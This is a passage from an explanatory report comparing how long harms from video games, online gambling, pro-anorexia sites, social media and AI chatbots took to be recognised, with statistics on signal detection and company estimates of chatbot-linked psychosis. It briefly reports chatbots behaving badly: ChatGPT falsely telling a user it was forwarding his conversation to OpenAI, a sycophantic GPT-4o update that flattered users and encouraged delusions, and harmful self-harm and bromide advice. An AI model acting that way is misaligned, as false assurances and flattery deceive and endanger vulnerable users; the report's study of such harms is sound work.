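Experts who discussed Pierre's patient in Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* thought that only long-term data could settle whether chatbots trigger psychosis or amplify it. Chat logs could provide some of those data. Psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco, hope to use them to learn how AI psychosis develops, as López González reports in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. A log preserves the order of events better than a patient's memory, so it may show whether strange beliefs were present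 in the first messages or appeared only after weeks of conversation.

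## How long each stage took, and why

Three years after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Danish psychiatrists published a count of patients whom chatbots might have harmed. Video game researchers took twenty-six years to reach a comparable stage. The table compares all five technologies, with years since release in brackets.

| Stage | Video games | Online gambling | Pro-anorexia websites | Social media | AI chatbots |
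|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 1972 | About 1995 | About 1999 | 2004 | November 2022 |
| First anecdote or warning | 1982 (10) | 1996 (1) | 2001 (2) | By 2011 (7) | March 2023 (0.3) |
| First case report | 1982 (10) | – | – | – | December 2025 (3.1) |
| First estimate of frequency | 1998 (26) | 2002 (7) | 2006 (7) | 2013 (9) | November 2025 (3) |
| First experiment or follow-up study | About 2011 (39) | 2007 (12) | 2006 (7) | By 2018 (14) | Not reached |
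| Provisional diagnosis | 2013 (41) | Not needed | Not needed | Not reached | Not reached |
| Official diagnosis | 2022 (50) | In the DSM since 1980 | In the manuals before the web | Not reached | Not reached |

A dash means that there is no clear first case report. The 2011 date for games refers to a two-year study of 3,034 pupils in Singapore by Douglas Gentile and colleagues. Two of the frequency estimates don't directly measure how common the harm was. The 2006 survey counted patients who had visited pro-anorexia sites, not patients harmed by them, and the 2013 study only tested whether social media use was associated with depression. For chatbots, the entries from the case report onwards mainly concern delusions.

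Gaming disorder took 50 years to reach clinical recognition. The first case report appeared after ten years, and researchers first followed a large group of players over time 29 years later. The provisional diagnosis came two years after that, and the official one took effect another nine years later. The slow build-up of research between the first case report and the large study therefore accounts for more than half of the delay, and the steps after the provisional diagnosis account for less than a fifth.

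Even this overstates how slow researchers were, because the provisional diagnosis mainly covers online games. The first online games with hundreds of thousands of subscribers, *Lineage* and *EverQuest*, opened in 1998 and 1999. Counting from 1998, the provisional diagnosis took 15 years and the official one took 24.

For every technology except social media, more time passed between the first warning and the first estimate than between release and the first warning. The first estimate for social media came soon after the paediatricians' warning, but thirteen more years of research have not produced agreement.

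Years are also a poor unit for comparing products that spread at different speeds. A product that seriously harms one in 100,000 users each year harms about one person a year when it has 100,000 users and 5,000 when it has 500 million. Hardly anyone in Britain gambled online in 2001, whereas ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users within three years. Doctors may have noticed the chatbot cases sooner because there were more of them.

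### Causes of delay

Some harms develop slowly, and better research would not have revealed them much sooner. Gambling is the clearest case. Bankruptcies began to rise about two years after American states allowed online betting, and callers to the South African helpline had been gambling for an average of seven years.

Bardone-Cone and Cass published their first results on pro-anorexia websites about seven years after the sites appeared. Researchers took much of that time to notice the question and organise studies to answer it. Slow onset cannot explain the delay, because the experiment needed only 25 minutes of each student's time to show an effect on mood.

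The UK government's *Feasibility Study of Methods and Data to Understand the Impact of Smartphones* (2025) explains why research on smartphones' effects is slow. Winning a grant can take more than a year, and researchers often need several attempts. They then need ethical and legal approval, and a study that follows people over time usually needs at least three rounds of data before researchers can conclude much about cause. With peer review, the process can take four years or more. Existing long-term studies could save time, but about 92% of participants in the British ones are over 45, so they reveal little about children.

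A product may change before a study's results appear. The UK government study contrasts social media with cars. A car model stays the same while engineers test it, but two teenagers can see entirely different things on Instagram on the same day, and different things again a few months later. The best causal study of Facebook, published in 2022, examined the website as it was in 2004 and 2005. Chatbots change even faster. The medical professional whom Pierre and colleagues treated was using a newer version of ChatGPT by her second psychotic episode, three months after her first. A company can reply that a study tested an old version, and researchers have to start again to find out whether that matters.

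Companies also hold data that outsiders need. The betting site bwin shared its records, and researchers published their first analysis about two years after the customers opened their accounts. Meta kept its research private for one to five years, and outsiders mostly relied on people's estimates of their own use. In one review of 126 studies cited by the UK government, only five of 235 measures of social media use were based on recorded data. People estimate their own use badly, which makes a real effect harder to find.

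Disagreement over causation has delayed consensus on social media more than on any of the other technologies. Researchers still dispute whether more hours online do more damage, and those hours can include anything from a chat with a friend to a video about self-harm. This limits the comparison people often make with cigarettes, since more smoking reliably does more damage.

The dispute over gaming was just as heated but caused little delay. WHO's member states adopted gaming disorder as a diagnosis two years after the open letter against it, while researchers still disagreed.

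The slow revision of diagnostic manuals also accounts for part of the delay in recognizing gaming disorder, but only part. The next full edition of the DSM came out in 2013, so gaming would have had to wait until then even if the 1998 survey had been convincing. But the survey was not convincing, and in 2013 the APA still thought the evidence insufficient for an official diagnosis. ICD-11 took effect eight years after WHO's first expert meeting in 2014, and WHO spent some of that time gathering evidence it would have needed anyway.

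### Two harms recognised within months

On 16 December 1997, about 4.6 million Japanese households watched an episode of the cartoon *Pokémon*, according to Sheets in *How Pokémon sent hundreds of Japanese children to hospital in 1997*. In one scene, the screen flashed red and blue twelve times a second for a few seconds. *Electroclinical characteristics of photosensitive epilepsy* reports that 685 children had seizures. Of those who went to hospital after a seizure, 76% had never had one before, according to *Case of convulsive seizure developing during electroretinographic recordings*.

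Doctors could connect the seizures to the programme almost at once because so many children had them at the same moment. They could also explain the seizures because they had known since the 1940s that flickering light can provoke abnormal brain activity in susceptible people. Three British viewers had had seizures during a television advert in 1993. *Photo-Dependent Reflex Seizures* lists a 1998 study of nearly 700 people affected by the episode, most of them children, which suggested that deep red flicker could reveal a sensitivity to light in young people who had seemed healthy.

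Japan and Britain quickly drew up guidelines for broadcasters. These restrict flashes faster than three per second and those that fill more than a quarter of the screen, and seizures attributed to television then became less common in Japan (*Red‐light flashing pens and seizures in children*).

The same broadcast also produced a false alarm. More than 12,000 children reported symptoms, but doctors diagnosed photosensitive epilepsy in only a tiny fraction of them, according to Radford and Bartholomew in *Pokémon Contagion*. They attribute most of the other cases, which came after dramatic news reports about the first seizures, to mass psychogenic illness, in which real symptoms spread through anxiety rather than a physical cause. Even if all 685 seizures were genuine, they were less than 6% of the reports, so estimating the danger of flashing images from the number of reports would have overstated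 it by a factor of at least 17.

The outbreak of vaping lung injury in the United States in 2019 took weeks to recognise. Pray, Atti and colleagues (2020), in *E-cigarette, or Vaping, Product Use–Associated Lung Injury Among Clusters of Patients*, describe eight linked patients in Wisconsin, aged 16 to 20, who fell ill between 18 June and 21 July. The state's health department learned of five previously healthy adolescents with severe lung injuries on 10 July, and on 1 August it alerted the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency.

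On 16 August the CDC asked doctors to report possible cases, and on 30 August it issued fuller advice, according to Senate committee testimony by Anne Schuchat, then the agency's second-in-command (Schuchat, 2019, in *Examining the Response to Lung Illnesses and Rising Youth Electronic Cigarette Use*). Hospital admissions peaked at 215 a week in mid-September (Krishnasamy, Hallowell and colleagues, 2020, *Characteristics of a Nationwide Outbreak of E-cigarette, or Vaping, Product Use*). By 18 February 2020, states had reported 2,807 hospital cases or deaths (CDC, 2020, *Outbreak of Lung Injury Associated with the Use of E-Cigarette, or Vaping*).

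Investigators needed several more months to find the likely cause. In early October, *E-cigarette Product Use, or Vaping, Among Persons with Associated Lung Injury* (Ghinai, Pray and colleagues, 2019) reported that 87% of 86 patients interviewed in Illinois and Wisconsin had vaped THC, the main intoxicating ingredient of cannabis. In December, researchers reported finding vitamin E acetate, an additive that dealers used to dilute THC liquids, in lung fluid from 48 patients in 16 states. The CDC still could not rule out other chemicals, partly because 14% of patients with available information said they had vaped only nicotine.

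Recognition of this outbreak looks much slower when measured from the release of e-cigarettes. They reached the American market in 2007, and the first documented case of related lung disease dates from 2012, according to *Review of Cases of E-Cigarette or Vaping Product Use-Associated Lung Injury (EVALI)*. But the product that caused most of the injuries was probably much newer. Some of the eight Wisconsin patients had used the same brands for up to a year without falling ill, and then all eight developed symptoms within about a month. Pray and colleagues suspect that someone changed the contents shortly before June 2019. Police seizures in Minnesota support this, since the cartridges from a September 2019 raid all contained vitamin E acetate and products seized in 2018 did not.

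Recognition took about two months counting from that change, rather than twelve years. The starting date also matters for chatbots. If the GPT-4o update of April 2025 made some users ill, counting from ChatGPT's release adds more than two years before that version existed.

Acute onset helped in both cases because patients and doctors could still remember what had happened just before. The Wisconsin cases also stood out because doctors rarely see lung failure in previously healthy 17-year-olds. Doctors had no specific test for the injury and had to rule out infections and other causes, but five such patients were enough to start an investigation. Doctors at a hospital that admits 200 people a year with a first psychotic episode would hardly notice five more.

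Mandatory reporting contributed less to the discovery. The Virginia Department of Health's letter *Reporting of Lung Injury Associated with Vaping* (2019) required doctors to report suspected cases immediately, but it was dated 2 October, after the outbreak had peaked. States passed their data to the CDC voluntarily, and Schuchat complained that the agency often relied on paper forms and fax machines. The requirement could help officials count cases once they knew what to look for, but the first warning came from people who had noticed something strange.

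### Forgotten harms and false alarms

Each of the five technologies became well known because somebody raised an alarm that lasted long enough for researchers to study it. The comparison leaves out alarms that faded and harms that nobody noticed, so it cannot show how often an early warning turns out to be right.

The psychologist Amy Orben, who later led the British review of social media research, examined some earlier alarms about new technologies. One came from the American paediatrician Mary Preston, who reported on hundreds of children aged 6 to 16 in 1941. Preston concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films, and she compared their habit to a chronic alcoholic's drinking. In her study, the children who listened and watched the most were more nervous and slept and ate worse.

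Radio ownership had grown rapidly by the time Preston wrote, according to *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020). Americans owned 1.5 million radios in 1923 and 44 million in 1940. By 1936 about nine in ten New York households had one, and children in those homes listened for one to three hours a day. In 1935 a leading child-study expert complained that no lock would keep radio out of the home.

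Few parents today would worry about a child who listened to radio plays. Orben argues that such alarms recur in a cycle, which she named after Sisyphus, the figure in Greek myth who had to push a boulder up a hill for ever because it always rolled back down. The cycle has four stages:

- People become worried about a new technology, often because it spreads while some other problem, such as youth crime, is getting worse.
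- Politicians take up the worry, which costs them little, and ask scientists for answers.
- Scientists start almost from nothing, because they have no shared theory that would let them apply what they learned about the last technology.
- Their results arrive too late to guide policy, and attention moves to a newer technology.

According to Orben, researchers also repeat the same steps with each new technology. They first ask whether the whole technology harms all children, and later ask which children it affects and which content matters. Then another technology appears and they return to the first question. Social media research fits this pattern. It began with total screen time and took years to reach late-night use, self-harm content and how strongly a teenager reacts to other people's success.

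Alarm can also continue despite evidence against it. A major study in 1961 found that television did not make children more aggressive, but an American task force later named television violence as a major contributor to violent behaviour. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency, and legislators restricted them. Youth aggression remained a problem, and politicians later blamed video games. Lee and colleagues also list jazz, rock and roll, *Dungeons & Dragons* and Harry Potter as earlier targets of alarm.

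Orben's history does not quite show that all of these were false alarms. People stopped asking whether crime dramas harmed nervous children, partly because the children who grew up with radio became the parents, but nobody had proved the dramas harmless. *What I didn’t grow up with is dangerous* reports that people who have personal experience of a technology are less likely to believe that it corrupts the young. Familiarity could reassure people about a harmful product as easily as about a safe one.

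The table also offers some evidence against the most pessimistic version of Orben's argument. The wait for a first estimate fell from 26 years for games to between seven and nine years for the next three technologies, and to three years for chatbots. Faster adoption explains some of the drop, but researchers also had better tools and reused methods from one technology to the next, even if they did not reuse theories. The Danish team could search more than ten million electronic notes, which nobody could have done in 1982.

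Harms that nobody noticed would bias the comparison in the other direction, because their recognition lag never ends. Nobody can list them, but vaping shows what one might look like. Doctors published a few cases of lung disease in vapers between 2012 and 2019, and Krishnasamy and colleagues note that emergency departments had long seen a low, steady rate of visits linked to vaping. Some of those patients may have had the same injury. If the contents of the cartridges had not changed in 2019, their cases might have continued to attract little medical attention.

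### What to expect for AI

Five cases are too few for a precise forecast, especially since social media and chatbots are still unfinished. Statisticians call such cases censored because their final lag is known only to be longer than the time already passed. Leaving them out would make recognition look faster than it is. Gaming is the only case that has reached a new official diagnosis.

The estimated chance that chatbots will lead to a new official diagnosis depends heavily on which older technologies are counted. Laplace's rule of succession, a method for very small samples, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. One of the four older technologies led to a new diagnosis, so the rule puts the chance for chatbots at two in six, or 33%. Adding novels, radio, comic books and television, none of which led to one, lowers the chance to two in ten, or 20%. Neither estimate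 is very reliable, and the true chance for AI psychosis may be lower still, because doctors can already diagnose these patients with existing conditions.

The ranges below are therefore judgements. They apply to harms that turn out to be real and come from widely used AI products. Perhaps one in four such harms would fall outside the range at any given stage.

| Stage | Years from release in the five cases | Cautious range for AI |
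|---|---|---|
| First anecdote or warning | 0.3 to 10 | Under 2 years |
| First case report | 3 and 10 | 1 to 5 years |
| First estimate of frequency | 3 to 26 | 2 to 8 years |
| First experiment or follow-up study | 7 to 39; chatbots not yet after 4 | 4 to 12 years |
| Broad agreement on cause and frequency | Not reached for any of the five | 10 years or more, or never |
| Provisional diagnosis | 41; social media not yet after 22, chatbots not yet after 4 | 6 to 30 years, or never |
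| Official diagnosis | 50; social media not yet after 22, chatbots not yet after 4 | 10 to 40 years, or never |

Anecdotes should come quickly because AI products reach millions of people within months and journalists now look for such stories. A case report needs a patient, a doctor who asks about AI, and several months for writing and review. The first case report on chatbots took about three years, but the next harm could take less time because doctors now know about the first cases. A first estimate could take as little as two years because hospitals can search their existing records. It could take up to eight if the harm never reaches a hospital or nobody writes it down, because it will then need a survey.

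Experiments and follow-up studies depend more on funding and time. A team that applied for a grant after the press reports of mid-2025 could easily take until 2029 or 2030 to publish. Researchers with access to chat logs or an existing group of participants could be faster. Both would have little earlier research to build on, since the UK government study found no systematic review of AI chat applications and teenagers' mental health in 2025. The table's range for AI psychosis is late 2026 to 2034.

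Agreement on cause and frequency may take much longer. If a harm is rare, researchers need data on very many users, which only the companies have. The companies may also replace the models being studied before the results appear.

A provisional diagnosis for AI psychosis could come sooner than the one for gaming did because the APA no longer waits for a new edition of the DSM. It is still unlikely before 2028, since researchers would have to propose criteria and show that clinicians can apply them consistently. An official diagnosis needs stronger data and then a review, which took more than two and a half years for prolonged grief disorder. WHO's five-year cycle could add to the wait, so the early 2030s are a reasonable estimate for the earliest official diagnosis. A simple code for recording chatbot involvement, like the one for online gambling, is more likely than a new disorder.

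The type of harm may be a better guide to how long recognition takes than the type of technology. Doctors did not need years of surveys to recognise the harm when a patient followed a chatbot's suggestion and poisoned himself with sodium bromide, because the mechanism was known and they could measure the bromide in his blood. Similar harms could be recognised as quickly as the *Pokémon* seizures were. Delusions can also begin suddenly, but they look much like delusions with other causes, so researchers had to read patients' notes and chat logs to find a chatbot's part in them. Emotional dependence develops gradually, has no agreed threshold and is common in mild forms, so it is most likely to follow the slow course of gaming or social media, with many years between parents' first worries and an answer that most researchers accept.

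## Which signals arrived first, and how far they could be trusted

Staff at OpenAI were worrying about people's dependence on chatbots in 2020, two years before the company released ChatGPT. Other companies could already build on its language models, and one made Replika, an app for creating chatbot friends. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that when Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote in social media forums that they needed their companions to manage depression, anxiety and suicidal tendencies. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested the company's model with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance.

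About five years after the forum posts, Danish psychiatrists published the first count of patients whom chatbots might have harmed. The posts described dependence, but the largest group of Danish patients had delusions.

The table ranks signals by how long before the first estimate of a harm's frequency they appeared. For pro-anorexia websites, that estimate is the patient survey of December 2006, and for chatbots it is the Danish study of November 2025.

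| Signal | Lead time over the first estimate | Main bias | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| User forums | About 7 years for pro-anorexia websites, 5 for chatbots | The most committed or distressed users post the most | Anyone, unless the forum is closed |
| Journalism | About 5 years for pro-anorexia websites, 2 years 8 months for chatbots | Reporters choose striking cases, and one story prompts others | Anyone |
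| Lawsuits | 13 months for chatbots | Lawyers choose the cases and the evidence | The parties, then the public |
| Complaints and emails to the company | 8 months for chatbots | People who feel helped do not complain | The company |
| Company usage data | A few weeks for chatbots, none for gambling or social media | Automated flags contain errors, and the company decides what to publish | The company |
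| Searches for help | Unknown, but about 2 years ahead of bankruptcies for American sports betting | News and adverts also prompt searches | Anyone, as totals |
| Helpline calls | Unknown, but immediate in New York after online betting began | Adverts carry the number | The helpline |
| Clinical notes | None, though staff had written the Danish notes months or years earlier | Doctors record only what they hear or ask about | Hospital staff and approved researchers |
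| Surveys | None, because a survey is often the first estimate | Poor memory and false positives | Researchers |
| Coroners' findings | None | Each covers one death | The court, then the public |
| Death statistics | None | Deaths have many other causes | Anyone, after a delay |

Video games are an exception to this order. The first known warning about them was a letter in a medical journal, published sixteen years before the first estimate.

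The lead times also overstate how useful the early signals were, because the five histories leave out alarms that faded.

### Forums, reporters and emails to the company

Forum posts appear early because people can write them without a doctor, an editor or a grant. But people who are doing well with a product have little reason to post about it, and a forum does not show how many of them there are. Readers may also disagree about what a post means. For example, members of pro-anorexia forums saw affectionate support in messages that alarmed therapists.

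Reporters can find cases that no single hospital would see. The *New York Times* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries) found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so 50 cases would be one in 16 million. The true rate is surely higher, but nobody can estimate how much higher from the cases reporters happened to find.

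In March 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other company leaders received a rush of puzzling emails from users who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that these emails first drew the company's attention to the new behaviour. They came about two months before *Rolling Stone* published its article on chatbots and delusions.

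These people were delighted with ChatGPT, so an ordinary complaints system would probably have missed them. Someone who believes a chatbot has revealed a great truth does not feel harmed. Relatives may complain for them, but only if they know about the conversations.

People who recognise the harm may still fail to report it. Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter, spent nearly a month in 2025 believing that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world was in his hands. When he realised that ChatGPT had been encouraging a delusion, he told it that OpenAI needed to know. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) describes how ChatGPT falsely assured him that it was passing the conversation to the company for review. With Brooks's permission, Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, read more than a million words of the conversation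 and found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages. The tools could therefore have identified the problem, but this does not show that OpenAI was using them to look for it at the time. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company's investigators were then searching for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child exploitation.

### Searches, helplines and courts

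Searches and helpline calls are useful because people make them in private, often before they tell a doctor. They were among the first signals to change when American states legalised sports betting. They may work less well for chatbots. Worried gamblers know what to search for, but a person who mistakenly thinks he has made a scientific discovery will not search for help with a delusion. Researchers also could not link a rise in calls to a general crisis line to chatbots unless staff asked callers about them.

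Lawsuits arrive later and cover fewer people, but courts can force companies to hand over documents. The number of lawsuits is a poor measure of how common a harm is, because it depends on publicity and on how actively lawyers look for clients. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported in February 2026 that a California court had recently combined mental health cases involving ChatGPT into one proceeding, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more. Several states then subpoenaed the company as part of an investigation into users' safety (Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026)). A rise in lawsuits after these events could reflect the new proceeding as much as new injuries.

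A coroner examines a single death in detail. The inquest into Molly Russell's death ended almost five years after she died, partly because the coroner needed records that only the platforms had. Consumer Reports' *Bad If True* says the companies delayed releasing them for years. A finding that takes this long comes too late to serve as an early warning, though it can still confirm a danger or prompt a change in the law.

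### How drug regulators turn reports into signals

Drug regulators have worked with unreliable reports for decades. A doctor or patient who suspects a medicine caused a reaction can report it without proving the connection. Regulators call these spontaneous reports, and Britain has collected them through its Yellow Card scheme since the 1960s.

Comparing drugs by their number of reports would be misleading. In 2024 there were 727 reports of suspected reactions to paracetamol in people and only 10 for the painkiller meloxicam, according to *Musculoskeletal adverse events in dogs receiving bedinvetmab (Librela)*, a commentary on the safety of a veterinary drug. Far more people take paracetamol, which probably explains the difference. The database doesn't record how many people took either drug, so nobody can calculate a rate from it.

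The proportional reporting ratio gets round part of this problem. It compares the share of a drug's reports that mention a particular reaction with the same share for other drugs. Suppose a regulator has these reports:

| | Psychosis | Other reactions | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | 10 | 190 | 200 |
| All other drugs | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Psychosis appears in 10 of the new drug's 200 reports, or 5%, and in 1,000 of the 100,000 reports for other drugs, or 1%. The ratio of these percentages is 5, so reports about the new drug are five times as likely to mention psychosis, even though other drugs have a hundred times as many reports of it.

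Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, proposed three minimum conditions for a signal: at least three cases, a ratio of at least 2, and a chi-squared statistic of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the numbers depart from what chance would produce. The imaginary drug easily meets all three conditions, with a chi-squared of about 32.

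Meeting the conditions only means somebody should investigate. Evans and colleagues applied them to 15 drugs that were new to the British market and found 481 signals between 1996 and 1998. Seventy percent were reactions doctors already knew about, and 13% were probably due to the disease the drug was treating. The remaining 17%, about 80 signals, needed further evaluation.

Signals caused by underlying disease could also mislead research on chatbots. People who take antidepressants often report depression because they were depressed to begin with. Similarly, a harmless chatbot could appear in many reports of psychosis if people who were already becoming ill turned to it.

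The European Medicines Agency (EMA), the European Union's drug regulator, tested the ratio on records from September 2003 to March 2007. EMA's *Validation of statistical signal detection procedures in eudravigilance post-authorization data* (2010) covers 405 medically important reactions that drug companies added to their product information in those years. The ratio would have identified 217 of them earlier than the usual methods did, by an average of almost two and a half years. It would have found 79 later and missed 109 during the study. For each reaction it caught early, staff would have had to assess about seven signals. EMA concluded that regulators should use the ratio alongside their other methods, and now regularly uses it to screen its own database.

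Publicity can distort the result. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* lists news coverage, social media and legal cases among the things that change how often people report. If a television programme about the imaginary drug prompted 20 more people to report psychosis, psychosis would make up 30 of its 220 reports. The ratio would rise from 5 to almost 14, even though the drug had become no more dangerous.

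Even without publicity, the ratio does not measure risk. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* explains that spontaneous reports contain no information about people who took a drug and had no problem. A ratio of 5 therefore does not mean the drug makes psychosis five times as likely.

General-purpose chatbots have no equivalent of the Yellow Card scheme. Drug companies have a legal duty to pass on reports of serious reactions, but neither doctors nor chatbot companies have a general duty to report a suspected delusion. There are also no agreed categories, so two people might record the same episode differently, one as a "spiritual awakening" and the other as "mania".

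Researchers also lack exposure data for chatbots. A drug regulator can follow up a signal by checking prescriptions for roughly how many people took the drug and at what dose. For a chatbot, the dose might be hours of conversation with a particular version of a model, and only the company knows that. The reporting ratio does not require the number of users, so researchers could calculate one from complaints about several chatbots once somebody has collected those complaints in a common format.

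### Why a clinic can see no cases

John Torous said from his own experience that the expected wave of patients with AI psychosis had never reached his Boston clinic. How informative such an observation is depends on how many patients the clinic has.

The Vanderbilt study found 13 cases per 100,000 psychiatric patients over more than three years. At that rate, the chance that a clinic with *n* patients sees no cases is (1 − 0.00013)ⁿ.

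| Patients seen | Chance of at least one case |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12% |
| 5,000 | 48% |
| 10,000 | 73% |
| 23,000 | 95% |

A clinic needs about 23,000 patients for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Dividing three by the rate gives nearly the same number. For the same chance of seeing at least three cases, enough for a small case series, the clinic would need about 48,000 patients.

A clinic that has treated 1,000 patients and seen no cases can be fairly confident that the rate is below about 3 in 1,000. But that limit is 23 times the Vanderbilt rate, and a clinic of that size would usually see no cases even if the Vanderbilt rate were correct.

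All these numbers assume that doctors recognise every case. If they recognise only one in four, the clinic needs 92,000 patients. Some patients tell a chatbot things they hide from their doctors and everyone else. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American, told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but not her therapist, her parents or her best friend (NPR, *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT*, 2026). A search of her therapist's notes could not have found those conversations.

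### How an average hides a large effect

Surveys and experiments can include far more people than a clinic, but they usually report averages. Suppose a product raises depression scores by one standard deviation in 1% of its users and has no effect on the rest. That is a severe effect, enough to move a typical person above about 84% of people, but the average for all users rises by only 0.01 standard deviations.

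If a technology lowered well-being by one standard deviation in 1% of its users and did not affect the rest, average well-being would fall by only 0.01 standard deviations. The typical link that Orben and Przybylski found between technology use and teenagers' well-being was about three times as large. An experiment would need about 157,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.01, and the Facebook and Instagram trial of 2020 had about 35,000 people in total. If the other 99% of users each benefited by 0.01 standard deviations, the average would show almost no effect.

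Counting people with severe symptoms helps little when only one user in a hundred is vulnerable. If 5% of people are above the cut-off for depression without the product, about 26% of the vulnerable group would be above it with the product, but the share among all users would rise only to about 5.2%. Researchers would have a much better chance of detecting the harm if they knew in advance who was vulnerable and could study that group alone. A reasonable sample would then be 32 people who had used the product and 32 who had not.

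Death statistics have a similar weakness. About 49,000 people die by suicide in the United States each year, and chance alone would typically move that total up or down by about 220, so nobody could detect an extra 100 deaths a year in the national figures. Death certificates also do not normally record whether a person had been using a chatbot. Taylor and colleagues faced the same difficulty when they looked for an effect of sports betting on suicide.

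### What companies measure

A chatbot company can avoid several of these problems because it has records of every conversation and user, but what it learns from them depends on what it chooses to measure.

In April 2025, OpenAI tested several candidate updates to GPT-4o on some of its users. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, users preferred one version and were more likely to return to it each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought this version was too eager to flatter people and keep them talking, but the company released it on 25 April. Users complained immediately, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. A few employees' impressions were a better warning than the usage figures. The company went back to its March version, which Altman also considered too sycophantic.

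Users may give high ratings to risky conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated system to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for those that might distort a user's view of reality, value judgements or actions. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with a moderate or severe potential for distortion received more approval than average. A company that relied on user approval to find its chatbot's mistakes would tend to overlook these conversations.

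In the study by Sharma and colleagues, fewer than one conversation in 1,000 had a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality, and about one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. The researchers mostly measured potential harm because they could not see what happened to people afterwards. Moderate and severe cases became more frequent in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. This may be because different people were submitting ratings, and the researchers do not attribute the increase to a particular model.

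OpenAI published its own estimates on 27 October 2025. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the share of users active in a given week who showed each kind of sign:

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Number of people, out of 800 million |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
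| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The same person can appear in more than one row, so adding the numbers together could count some people more than once. Some summaries also changed what the numbers meant. The Australian Psychological Society, for example, described the 1.2 million people in the second row as users who talk to ChatGPT about suicidal ideation, a broader group than those who show explicit signs of planning or intent.

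These figures don't show that ChatGPT caused the symptoms. Schizophrenia alone affects about 0.3% of people worldwide, so a product with 800 million users will have many who are psychotic for unrelated reasons. Mental health professionals also told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI might be understating the risk, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking, though most of them may never become ill.

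### Why a flag is not a case

OpenAI warned that its estimates could change materially, because small differences in measurement have a large effect when a problem is rare. Suppose a system checks one million users, of whom 0.01%, or 100 people, have psychosis or mania. If it flags 80% of real cases (its sensitivity) and correctly does not flag 99.95% of everyone else (its specificity), it will flag 80 real cases and about 500 people who have neither condition.

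| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Everyone else | 500 | 999,400 | 999,900 |
| All users | 580 | 999,420 | 1,000,000 |

Only 80 of the 580 flagged users are real cases, a positive predictive value of about 14%. The system wrongly flags only one healthy user in 2,000, but there are so many healthy users that false flags outnumber correct ones by about six to one. Counting every flagged user as a case would give a rate of 0.058%, almost six times the true rate.

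That imaginary result is close to OpenAI's 0.07%. If OpenAI's system had the same sensitivity and specificity, the true rate would be about 0.025%, or 200,000 people a week. With a specificity of 99.99%, it would be about 0.075%, or 600,000 people a week. Raising specificity by 0.04 percentage points therefore triples the implied rate. In its announcement, OpenAI did not give either measure for its system, but it acknowledged that it has to accept some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases.

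Clinicians could reduce the uncertainty by reading a random sample of flagged conversations and a much larger sample of unflagged ones. They would still be judging only text, so they might think someone writing a novel about a man who hears voices was ill, or miss a well-hidden delusion in someone who asked only about radio frequencies.

A detection system with many false positives can still track change. If its error rate stays constant, a jump in flags after an update would be worth investigating even if most flagged users are well. The comparison fails if the company changes the detection system at the same time, and OpenAI warned that its future measurements might not be directly comparable with earlier ones.

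### Company figures since October 2025

OpenAI's February 2026 update reported more than 900 million weekly users but gave no new estimate of how many showed signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal planning. The earlier rate of 0.07% would mean about 630,000 people, but the company had changed its models since that estimate, so the rate may have changed too.

In 2026, OpenAI reported that a new ChatGPT safety feature improved the share of safe responses by 39% in tests about suicide and self-harm and by 52% in tests about harming other people. These figures describe ChatGPT's responses, which can improve even while the number of people in distress rises.

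In October 2026 OpenAI published its first report on teenagers. According to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), average use was under 15 minutes a day, and fewer than 2% of teenagers used the chatbot for more than three hours without a break. The low average is compatible with a small group of very heavy users. If 2% of teenagers (20,000 in every million users) spent three hours a day on ChatGPT and the others spent 11 minutes, the average would still be below 15 minutes. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in the MIT study OpenAI took part in, the people who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. However, unhappy people may have used it more.

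OpenAI also reported that in nearly half of the teenage conversations with a break reminder, the user took a break or stopped within five minutes. Some users would have stopped anyway, so the figure means little without a comparison group that saw no reminder.

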